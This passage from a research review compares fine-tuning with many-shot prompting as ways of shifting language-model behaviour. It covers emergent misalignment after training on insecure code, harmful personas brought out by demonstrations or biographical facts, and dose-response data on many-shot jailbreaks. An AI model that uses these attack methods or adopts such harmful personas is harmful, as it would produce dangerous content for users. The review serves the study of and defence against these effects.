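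They then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. If both datasets had made the same harmful character more probable through the same direction, either removal should have reduced misalignment.

This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the belief view, in which one direction carries one harmful persona, but a more complex version is compatible with it. Subtracting average activations captures everything that differs between two sets of answers, and Zhang and colleagues note that models trained on insecure code also give more code-like answers to unrelated questions. So the direction from insecure code may combine a harmful persona with a tendency to write code. The removal experiment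 also covers only one pair of datasets in one model.

### The comparison with prompted models

The evidence so far concerns only fine-tuning. To compare it with prompting, Li and colleagues took four models fine-tuned on insecure code and induced harmful behaviour in the original versions in two other ways. They used either a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to be evil, or a set of eight demonstrations. This time they used all 2,000 prompts, because they had selected the subset of 822 using an evil system prompt. The first five columns of figures give the correlation between harm and distance from the insecure-code data.

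| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Average | Mean harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.856 | −0.644 | −0.645 | −0.836 | −0.745 | 27.7 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.079 | −0.280 | −0.663 | +0.693 | −0.082 | 49.9 |
| Eight demonstrations | +0.228 | −0.005 | +0.773 | +0.720 | +0.429 | 17.5 |

After fine-tuning, harm decreased as distance increased in all four models. When the models were given demonstrations instead, harm increased with distance in three of them and showed no trend in the fourth. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a prompted change of persona.

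The averages hide large differences between models. The system prompt's average correlation is near zero (−0.08), but it combines a strong negative correlation in Olmo with a strong positive one in Gemma. In Olmo, the system prompt produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. The results also depend on the distance measure. In the main experiment, replacing cosine distance with Euclidean distance reversed the sign of the correlation for the Gemma model trained on insecure code, because Euclidean distance in that model mostly reflects the length of the activation vectors.

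A larger problem is that the two methods used different data. Fine-tuning used about 6,000 pieces of insecure code, while the in-context examples were evil answers to the eight standard evaluation questions, such as the one about ruling the world. The comparison therefore changes the method, the content and the number of examples at once, and any of these could have caused the difference.

The distance measure adds to this problem. For all three methods, the researchers measured distance from the insecure code, which the prompted models never saw. Suppose the effect of demonstrations also fades, but with distance from the demonstrations. The eight questions are open-ended and conversational, so the prompts most like them probably lie far from the code. Harm would then be highest far from the code, giving the positive correlation found in three of the models. The +0.429 is therefore compatible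 with the kind of generalisation it is supposed to rule out for prompting.

A fair test would put the insecure-code examples in the prompt of one copy of the model, train another copy on the same examples, and measure how harm changes with distance from those examples in both. If harm faded with distance only after training, the two methods would differ in the way Li and colleagues propose. Their comparison shows only that the effects of fine-tuning on code spread differently from those of prompting with evil opinions.

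Mukherjee and colleagues provide a less direct comparison, because they compared training with steering a model's activations rather than with prompting. Unsafe behaviour generally spread less to other fields when they trained deeper layers, but not when they steered Qwen2.5-14B at deeper layers. This suggests that training can spread a behaviour in ways that shifting activations does not reproduce.

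### How firmly a prompt sets a role

The other half of the view, that a prompt sets a role for the whole conversation, is also only partly right. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, used system prompts to assign eight fictional characters to seven models and held dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The models kept to their characters less as the dialogues went on, and their scores on a personality questionnaire moved towards those of the same model without a character. The decline was steeper when the user asked for help with tasks than when the user interviewed the character. The dialogues filled well under the full context window, so the character description was still in context. The experiment did not test whether demonstrations would hold a role for more or less time than a description.

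A prompt's effects can also vary by topic. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. The classifier's output reversed for questions on that topic, so that it classified denials of conscious experience as non-factual rather than factual. Its output hardly changed for basic science questions. The prompt altered the model's internal representation of what is true mainly for the topic under discussion.

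This complicates an argument by Sturgeon and colleagues for a difference in kind. Their truth classifier showed a gap between role-play and emergent misalignment, and the models' behaviour did too. They had Llama-3.3-70B assert a false claim, then told it that many experts disagree. A model fine-tuned to speak as a historical figure stood by that figure's false beliefs 14% of the time. A model with emergent misalignment stood by false claims 56% of the time, and when a later question depended on such a claim, it reasoned from the claim in 82% of cases. The gap remained when they matched the amount of training data. They suggest that role-play selects a character, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world.

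But the fine-tuned historical figures fall on the role-play side of this gap, and the experiment didn't include a prompt of harmful demonstrations. If such a prompt also made the model stand by its false claims, the difference would depend on the kind of examples, not on whether the model was fine-tuned or prompted.

### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose another way training could differ from prompting. On their account, harmful fine-tuning may make a harmful Assistant more probable, but it also damages the model's ability to represent different characters and play each one consistently. They call this damage persona-model collapse. A formula for the log-odds of one persona cannot describe it, because such a formula treats the set of characters as fixed.

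One study tested the original versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models, along with versions trained on insecure code and versions trained on secure code. Each version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. In each role, it answered 30 questions about moral views ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

After training on insecure code, answers moved to the ends of the scale. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19% of cases before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Answers also became less repeatable. Costa and Vicente measure consistency as one divided by the average standard deviation of the repeated answers. Consistency fell by 75% on average after insecure code, but also by 60% after secure code, so fine-tuning itself causes much of the loss. The swings were wider after insecure code, when GPT-4o's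 ten answers to the same question in the same role differed by four points or more in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two cases after secure code and none before fine-tuning. None of the four models did detectably worse on a test of general knowledge.

The spread between characters rose by 70% on average, a result that fits the name "collapse" poorly. If the characters were blurring into each other, their average answers should have moved closer together. Costa and Vicente attribute the rise to the model playing its characters more crudely, with all-or-nothing answers in place of moderate ones, which is a loss of nuance rather than a failure to tell characters apart.

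More direct evidence comes from the activations of Qwen3-235B as it processed 1,000 character descriptions. Costa and Vicente computed the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances of the activations along their principal directions. The ratio estimates how many independent ways the characters differ, and it equals k when k directions have equal variance and the others have none. Shifting every character equally towards malice would not change it. In the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two kinds of training was only half a percentage point. With one training run per condition, these results are weak support for a general collapse, but they suggest some change near the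 output.

A prompt cannot cause lasting damage of this kind because it leaves the weights unchanged, but it might produce the same symptoms while it is in the context. In their closest test of this, Costa and Vicente had three of the original models answer as eight toxic characters, including a vengeful prison guard and a cult lieutenant. These characters scored low on care and fairness. The models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, kept high scores on both, and their scores on loyalty, authority and purity mostly rose. The fine-tuned models were therefore not simply playing one of these characters. But none of the eight resembles a programmer who hides vulnerabilities in other people's code, and the prompts described the characters without demonstrating their behaviour.

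Other evidence suggests that a prompt could weaken characters temporarily. In the long dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the characters drifted towards the default assistant and so presumably became more alike, whereas insecure code exaggerated the contrasts between characters. To settle the question, researchers could place harmful demonstrations before each character description and repeat the questionnaire. They would need a control with the same number of harmless demonstrations, since the results after secure code show how much instability can arise without harmful content.

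### Prompts as implicit weight updates

One line of theory seems to remove the distinction between the routes altogether, because it rewrites the effect of any prompt as a change in the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, start from the structure of a transformer, the standard design for language models. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a small network that processes each token separately. Let W be the first weight matrix of that small network, a the output of the attention step for a query token without demonstrations, and a + δ its output with them. The aim is to find a change ΔW that has the same effect on the query alone as the demonstrations have:

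(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ).

The smallest such change, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|².

Multiplying this by a gives Wδ, because aᵀa = |a|², so the equation holds exactly. ΔW has rank 1, like a very small LoRA addition. In a full transformer, the equivalence also needs a change to a bias vector in each layer. Dherin and colleagues checked the result in a ten-layer model, where the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended an earlier version of the theorem to all token positions, later layers and layers with normalisation.

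The result is correct, but it doesn't show that training on the demonstrations would find the same ΔW. For example, let W be the 2 by 2 identity matrix, and suppose the demonstrations change the attention output for one token from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The formula then gives a ΔW with a 1 in the lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. This ΔW has no effect on another token with attention output (0, 1), so that token needs its own update if the demonstrations would have changed the model's response to it too.

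The implicit update and the gradient step at the start of this section both have the form of a column vector times aᵀ, but a comes from the current query in the implicit update and from a training example in the gradient step. Fine-tuning therefore makes one fixed change, whose effect depends on how similar a query is to the training data, while a prompt corresponds to a new change for every token. Dherin and colleagues point out this contrast and conclude that a single fixed update cannot, in general, reproduce a prompt exactly. In a one-layer model, they approximated a prompt with a fixed update, but they found that update by fitting the model's prompted behaviour on up to 100 queries, not by training on the demonstrations.

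The update is also only one of infinitely many that would work for a given token, since adding any matrix M with Ma = 0 leaves the output unchanged. The formula gives the smallest, whereas gradient descent follows the loss on the training answers. The equivalence also holds for any prompt text and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues describe the updates from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they note that this is a matter of algebra. One can write any sequence of weight changes that way by choosing a suitable loss for each step.

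Experiments have given mixed results on whether the implicit updates resemble those of real training. For a transformer trained on linear regression, Dherin and colleagues found that the two kinds of update pointed in similar directions and reduced the error at similar rates. Earlier experiments with language models gave less support for the resemblance. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, found that in-context examples and fine-tuning changed LLaMA-7B's output probabilities differently and differed in how much the order of the examples mattered. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, showed that some of the apparent similarity came from how researchers had measured it. Untrained models, which cannot learn from demonstrations, had comparable similarity scores.

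## How many demonstrations in a prompt shift behaviour

The belief formula gives the shape of a model's response to demonstrations, but researchers have to measure how many demonstrations a given behaviour needs. Measured counts range from about six to several hundred, and the high ones come mostly from research on the many-shot jailbreaks described earlier. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, ran such experiments on models from 2023, mainly Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Their results amount to a dose-response curve, which shows how strongly a behaviour appears as the number of examples grows.

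### Harmful answers from Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues measured three behaviours: compliance with harmful requests, insults in reply to harmless questions, and answers to yes-or-no questions about malevolent personality traits. For the harmful requests, Claude 2.0 itself judged whether each answer was a refusal, and its judgements matched human labels in about 98% of 2,000 test cases. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers in four categories of request.

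| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Rates of harmful answers barely change with up to eight demonstrations. Most of the rise comes between 16 and 128, and the rates are still climbing at 205. Anil and colleagues summarise their results as no effect at 5 demonstrations and a consistent effect at 256. Even with 205 demonstrations, the model gave harmful answers to only 39% of violent or hateful requests, so a "consistent" effect does not mean that the model always complies.

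Insults needed far fewer demonstrations. Claude 2.0 insulted the user in more than half of its answers after about 8 demonstrations, though it took 256 to pass 90%. The transition point for this model therefore ranges from about 8 to more than 205 demonstrations, depending on the behaviour.

Anil and colleagues tested five models from several developers (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B) on personality questions about psychopathy. About 128 demonstrations were enough for all five to give the psychopathic answer almost every time.

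### The power law

The percentage of harmful answers is a poor measure when it is close to zero, because a real change may not show up in a few hundred samples. Anil and colleagues therefore also used the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is −log p(harmful answer | prompt), averaged over many requests. This is the same quantity that fine-tuning uses as its loss. It can fall a long way before the first harmful answer appears in a sample. As the number of demonstrations n grew, it followed a power law:

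NLL = C·n^(−α) + K.

C is the part of the NLL that further demonstrations can remove, measured after one demonstration. A higher C means the behaviour starts out less likely. The exponent α measures the speed of learning, and K is the floor that the NLL approaches as n grows. If K is zero, log NLL = log C − α·log n, which is a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes.

Under this law, halving the removable part always requires multiplying the number of demonstrations by 2^(1/α). That means twice as many when α = 1 and four times as many when α = 0.5. For any given α, going from 100 demonstrations to 200 has the same proportional effect as going from 10 to 20.

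K can be close to zero for a yes-or-no question but not for a written answer, because the NLL sums over every token of one particular text. In the four misuse categories, the NLL came to several hundred. Most of that total probably reflects wording rather than a tendency to refuse, since a model that was certain to comply could still word its answer in countless other ways. Such an NLL can't be converted into a rate of harmful answers, so Anil and colleagues also sampled answers and classified them.

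The same law held when Anil and colleagues tested the base model of Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on six harmless sets of questions, including logic, trivia and common sense. They take the match as some evidence that harmful demonstrations work through the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning.

The evidence is limited, because different mechanisms can produce a power law. Anil and colleagues give an example themselves. Suppose that one part of the network condenses each demonstration into a vector vᵢ and passes on only the average,

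h = (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n,

and that the rest of the network computes its answer from h. As n grows, h settles towards its long-run mean. The deviations from that mean are random and point in all directions, so to first order they cancel out in the expected success rate. What remains is a second-order term in proportion to 1/n. The success rate therefore approaches its limit as a power law with exponent 1, although nothing in this toy model represents a speaker. They did not test whether real models work this way. But the example means that a power law alone is no evidence for the view that demonstrations update a belief about who is speaking.

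Anil and colleagues compared five sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family and found that on many tasks the larger ones learned faster, with a higher α. On those tasks, a larger model needs fewer demonstrations to reach the same probability of a harmful answer, and its advantage grows with the length of the prompt.

### From a power law to an S-shaped curve

A power law has no sudden jump in it, yet the rates in the table hardly move at first and then climb quickly. For a yes-or-no question the two descriptions are compatible, because the probability is e^(−NLL). With the invented values C = 16, α = 1 and K = 0:

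| Demonstrations | NLL | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 8 | 2 | 14% |
| 16 | 1 | 37% |
| 32 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 128 | 0.125 | 88% |

Each doubling of the number of demonstrations halves the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the behaviour, with no threshold at any point. The probability of the behaviour still follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. It stays near zero at first, rises steeply between about 4 and 32 demonstrations, and then flattens as it nears 100%.

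The belief formula of Bigelow and colleagues also gives an S-shaped curve, which resembles Anil and colleagues' law in the middle but differs at high demonstration counts. In the earlier example with b = −4, the NLL is 0.69 after 16 demonstrations, 0.018 after 64 and 0.000006 after 256. Going from 16 to 64 demonstrations divides the NLL by 38, and going from 64 to 256 divides it by about 3,000, whereas a power law with K = 0 would divide it by the same factor both times.

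On the personality questions, Anil and colleagues found straight lines on logarithmic axes once there were enough demonstrations, which favours the power law in that range. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to probabilities, where 99% and 99.99% are nearly the same, so their high correlations don't help distinguish the two formulas there. Averaging could also produce the straight lines if a few questions have much later transition points than the rest, because those questions would keep the average NLL high after the NLL on the others had dropped almost to zero.

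The averaging method also affects the estimated transition point. If a model gives the harmful answer with probability 98% on one question and 2% on another, the average probability is 50%, but the average NLL converts back to a probability of 14%. A transition point calculated from the average NLL therefore comes later than one calculated from average probabilities.

### Newer models

The three small models from 2024 that Bigelow and colleagues tested also took on harmful personas within 128 demonstrations. The researchers had chosen traits they expected the models to adopt almost completely by that point, so the result is weak evidence about behaviours that are harder to bring out. Narcissism had a later transition point than the other four traits, perhaps because each narcissistic answer is weaker evidence for its persona. Getting the models to swap the labels for positive and negative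 financial news took substantially more demonstrations than any of the personas.

Compliance with harmful requests now varies widely between models. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured compliance on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, before testing a defence. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 22.0% of requests after 32 demonstrations and 39.5% after 256. Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations. Larger models complied much less often, with rates of 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 at 256 demonstrations. The measurements start at 32 demonstrations, so they do not show how often these models would have complied without any.

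Chen and colleagues also report 10.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10.2% for GPT-4o with 32 demonstrations, but that count is doubtful. The same comparison lists 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen at 32 demonstrations, while elsewhere they report those figures for 64 and 256 demonstrations, respectively.

Claude 2.0 complied with 39 to 73% of harmful requests after 205 demonstrations, so the rates of 10 to 12% suggest progress. However, the tests used different requests and judges, and the progress is not uniform, as the two small models show. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their counts may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

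Chen and colleagues also tracked the two small models' activations as the number of demonstrations grew and the harmful request stayed the same. They projected the activations at the last token onto two dimensions that separate harmful from harmless requests. As the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 16, the activations moved steadily from the harmful side until they were entirely on the harmless side. Yet even with 32 demonstrations, Qwen complied with only 22% of requests. The internal shift therefore comes before the change in behaviour and is not enough to make the model comply.

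### Harmless facts about Hitler

Far fewer demonstrations can be enough to shift behaviour when they point to a famous person. In their main experiment, Berczi and colleagues placed up to 32 harmless facts about Hitler's life in the prompt, each written as a question with a first-person answer. No single answer identifies him.

The researchers tested identity by asking the model for its name, birthplace, parents' names and year of birth. They tested alignment with five unrelated questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world and whom it would invite to a dinner party of historical figures. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations, which gave 100 answers per test for each number of facts. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and scored the other answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

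Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler in half its answers after about 6 facts and in nearly all of them after 15. The rise followed the S-shaped curve of the belief formula. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 after about 10 facts, and to between 20 and 30 with 32 facts. With 100 answers, a rate of 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the transition point of 6 facts is approximate.

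How far the score falls depends on the questions. On a broader set of 38, the average dropped only from about 91 to 74. Many of these questions concern AI and society, and the Hitler persona hardly affects the answers to them. On the emergent misalignment questions within the set, the average fell from about 91 to 68. All these figures are average scores, not rates, so a score of 53 could mean that half the answers were appalling or that nearly all were somewhat bad.

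Other models needed more facts than Llama or changed less. Qwen3-Next 80B adopted the identity more slowly, and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant of the three. The rate at which GPT-4.1 named itself as Hitler levelled off at about 90%, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80, so a model can claim the identity nearly every time and still answer most other questions acceptably.

Which model changes more easily also depends on the persona. Berczi and colleagues tested facts about the Terminator, a film character who is a killer in the story set in 1984 and a protector in the one set in 1995. With the 1984 version, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers 44% of the time after a single fact and levelled off at 70 to 79%, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32 facts. With the 1995 version, both stayed at 2 to 8%. GPT-4.1 resists the 1984 Terminator less than Llama does but resists another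 persona more, so no single number can describe how easily a model changes character. Berczi and colleagues suggest that this depends on how strongly pretraining has represented each persona. For three US presidents, 32 facts brought out related answers in 40 to 60% of cases.

### Why the counts differ so much

Llama identifies as Hitler half the time after six facts, while the 2023 models gave the psychopathic answer almost every time after 128 demonstrations of personality answers. These numbers differ by more than a factor of twenty, partly because they correspond to different levels of reliability. Llama needed about 15 facts to identify as Hitler almost every time, which reduces the gap to a factor of eight or nine.

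The choice of model may explain much of the remaining gap between the two kinds of demonstration. Llama-3.1-70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3 70B, needed only a few demonstrations to take on Bigelow and colleagues' personas. On yes-or-no personality questions, the two kinds may not differ at all when the models are similar. Requests for harmful content took many more demonstrations. Claude 2.0 needed about 128 to produce deceptive content half the time, and 205 were not enough for violent content.

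In the belief formula with α = 0.5 and no steering, the transition point is (b/γ)² demonstrations, where b is the log prior odds and γ sets the evidence per demonstration. The transition point rises from 6 to 128 when |b/γ| rises from about 2.4 to 11.3, less than a fivefold increase. A large difference in the number of demonstrations can therefore come from a moderate difference in log prior odds, evidence per demonstration, or both.

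Biographical facts are probably strong evidence of who is speaking, because few people fit several of them at once. For example, a fact that is true of one possible speaker in a thousand raises the log-odds of that speaker by log 1,000, or 6.9. If a psychopathic persona would answer "Yes" to a question 90% of the time and the alternative speaker 30% of the time, a "Yes" adds only log 3, or 1.1. If γ differed by the same ratio, the transition point would differ by a factor of about 40. The advantage is smaller in practice because real facts overlap. Once a prompt has established that the speaker was born in Austria near the German border, for example, a second fact about the region adds little.

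Prior odds are harder to compare because nobody has measured them separately from the curves. Safety training lowers the odds that a model complies with a harmful request, but does much less to stop it answering a question about its birthplace. Resistance to harmful content can't be the whole explanation, though, because developers also train against insults, and Claude 2.0 began to insult users after only 8 demonstrations. So few may have been enough because a rude reply to a question about cooking is very strong evidence that the speaker is not a polite assistant.

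The behaviours also place different demands on the model. To name Hitler, the model only has to recognise the person the facts describe and write a few words. A personality answer is a single "Yes" or "No", so a model that answers at random already matches the persona half the time. In the misuse categories, Claude 2.0 had to write an answer without refusing for the attempt to count as a success. Even within Berczi and colleagues' experiment, the same facts changed the model's stated name far more than its answers to the 38 questions. A count of demonstrations is therefore meaningful only when reported with the behaviour and the threshold used to measure it.

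### When more demonstrations stop helping or do harm

In the belief formula, every fitting demonstration raises the log-odds, so a curve can flatten but never fall. Some measured curves do fall, such as that of Llama-3.1-8B, which complied with harmful requests less often beyond 64 demonstrations in Chen and colleagues' tests. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, also found that attack success rates on open models from 2024 fell and then rose again as prompts grew. Success rates followed the length of the context more closely than the number of demonstrations. Part of what looks like accumulating evidence may therefore be an effect of length. An experiment can separate the two by padding the shorter prompts with unrelated text until all are equally long.

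On harmless tasks, the useful number of demonstrations depends on how much the model has to learn. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, had models sort customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B improved until the prompt held 50 to 70 demonstrations per category (about 3,900 to 5,400 in total). Llama-3.3-70B did better with small and moderate numbers of demonstrations but lost accuracy with the largest number. For school mathematics, a few demonstrations gave most of the benefit, and for translation, even many gave only small gains.

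Accuracy stopped improving after fewer demonstrations when each one was long. When Upasani and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B demonstrations with worked reasoning for graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose until there were 4 demonstrations, levelled off and then fell. They suggest that demonstrations compete for the model's attention, so each one has less influence as the prompt gets longer. This would explain both the plateaus and the declines, but they did not test it.

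The choice of demonstrations matters as well as their number. With the bank messages, Upasani and colleagues found that demonstrations similar to the query worked best in small numbers, while a random selection worked better in large ones. Similar examples repeat each other, so adding more of them brings less new information. Changing only the order of the demonstrations shifted accuracy by 2 to 3%.

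*MachineLearningLM* (2025) tested models on predictions from tables of data and found that reasoning models gained little from long prompts. Going from 8 to 512 demonstrations improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini by about 4.7% and that of o3-mini by about 1.8%, although o3-mini's accuracy declined between 64 and 512. The paper's own model, which was further trained for this kind of task, gained more than 15% and kept improving up to 1,024 demonstrations. The added demonstrations therefore still contained useful information after o3-mini had stopped benefiting from them.

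A few demonstrations can also be worse than none. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics. The table gives the models' F1 scores, which combine missed and wrongly assigned articles into one number, where 1 is perfect.

| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
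| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Llama 3.3 70B performed best with no demonstrations. Its performance dropped sharply with two, then partly recovered as more were added. Llama 4 Scout also performed worse with any number of demonstrations than with none. Llama 3.1 8B improved greatly with one demonstration but lost nearly all of that gain with eight.

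Some of this may come from the particular demonstrations. Dwivedi and Soni used a fixed set for each count, always ordered by topic, so they could not separate the effect of number from the effects of selection and order. With fewer than four demonstrations, at least one of the four topics has no example, which may make a model less likely to predict that topic. Scoring can also distort such curves. Their first script failed to recognise many correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B because the model had added an explanation, so its measured performance was far too low. The drop at two demonstrations remained after they corrected the script.

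## How many training examples shift behaviour, and comparisons with prompting

The amount of in-context demonstration can be measured mostly by the number of examples, but the amount of fine-tuning depends on the number of unique examples, the number of epochs and the learning rate. Experiments rarely vary all three. The most detailed measurements of emergent misalignment track each model through one training run instead of training new models on smaller datasets.

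### Insecure code, step by step

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights on insecure code. For the open models, they used LoRA and one epoch of 5,400 examples in batches of 128, or 43 steps. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "To gain more influence over humans, I would", three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Because any fine-tuning can lower this score, they also trained a copy of each model on secure code. They counted a model as misaligned only if its insecure-code copy scored significantly lower than its secure-code copy.

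Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this criterion in both training runs. Three other models met it in one run, and the remaining seven never did, though one of those seven had results from only one run. Larger models tended to show a bigger effect (a correlation of 0.67), but this depends heavily on the few models above 200 billion weights. GPT-4o also became misaligned, but only 7.5% of its answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions counted as misaligned, compared with 20% in the original experiment. So even several thousand examples do not guarantee the effect, and its size can vary.

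Schreiber and Goldstein tested the models at intermediate steps to find out when misalignment appeared. For each run that ended in misalignment, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure copy was not significantly worse than the secure one. They also measured how much of the training task, writing insecure code, the model had learned by then. Each step in a one-epoch run uses 128 new examples, so the number of examples seen is 128 times the step number.

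| Model and run | Last safe step | Examples seen | Share of the coding task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 1,024 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 1,024 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 3,072 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 1,536 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second run | 28 | 3,584 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second run | 32 | 4,096 | 100.0% |
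| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second run | 36 | 4,608 | 98.5% |

In these runs, misalignment became detectable only after 1,000 to 4,600 examples, when the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. In five of the seven runs, stopping early would have avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. These counts are uncertain, since misalignment became detectable after 1,536 examples in one run of Qwen3-235B and after 3,072 in the other. A small effect could also have been present earlier without reaching statistical significance.

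This order is consistent with both views of fine-tuning. If training teaches a response to particular inputs, the response should appear on coding requests before it spreads to other requests. If training makes a malicious speaker more probable, insecure code may need a smaller shift in log-odds than a violent answer to an innocent question.

Early stopping may also leave a shift that ordinary questions do not reveal. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave Qwen3-235B system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour, the early-stopped version gave misaligned completions 43 to 48% of the time, compared with 52 to 53% for the fully trained version and 21 to 27% for the version trained on secure code. When a system prompt told DeepSeek-V3.1 to be evil, the early-stopped version (45%) was closer to the secure-code version (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%). For Qwen3-235B at least, the first 1,500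 to 3,000 examples probably had an effect that the standard test did not show.

### Learning rate, method and data

OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not give users intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein tried training GPT-4o on successive portions of the data, such as 100 examples at a time. Small portions produced no measurable change, and large ones skipped over the transition. When they lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default, GPT-4o still learned 97.7% as much of the coding task as at the default rate, but the gap in alignment between the insecure and secure versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. The effect of a given number of training examples therefore depends heavily on the learning rate.

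The same examples can also have very different effects depending on which weights the training changes. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B for one epoch on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 insecure programs. With low-rank LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers to the eight questions were misaligned. With full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, the figure was 0.3%, even though the learning rate was twice that of their standard LoRA runs. They suggest that a harmful persona is a shortcut to a lower loss when training can change little, and that full fine-tuning can change enough to learn the insecure code without it. The result comes from one model family, and some of their experiments used a single training run.

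Training on harmful medical advice shifts behaviour faster than training on insecure code. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, it lowered alignment scores in all 12 open models, and none had a safe checkpoint after step 4. If the batches again held 128 examples, the effect became detectable in every model within 512 examples. But many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, so a model that has only learned to give reckless advice may already score badly on them. Some of the speed therefore reflects the test's similarity to the training data.

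The proportion of harmful examples matters too. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. About 75% of the code answers had to be incorrect to cause emergent misalignment, but only about 25% of the health advice answers did.

### Ninety facts about Hitler

The closest comparison between training and prompting for a persona uses GPT-4.1. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned it on 90 of the harmless biographical facts they had also used as demonstrations in prompts. With no facts in the prompt, the fine-tuned model identified as Hitler in 71% of answers after two epochs (180 presentations) and 99% after five (450 presentations).

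Berczi and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's curve with facts in the prompt as similar to that of Llama 3.3 70B, which passed 50% at about six facts, except that GPT-4.1 levelled off at around 90%. Prompting therefore needed far fewer examples than training to bring out the persona, but training eventually brought it out more reliably.

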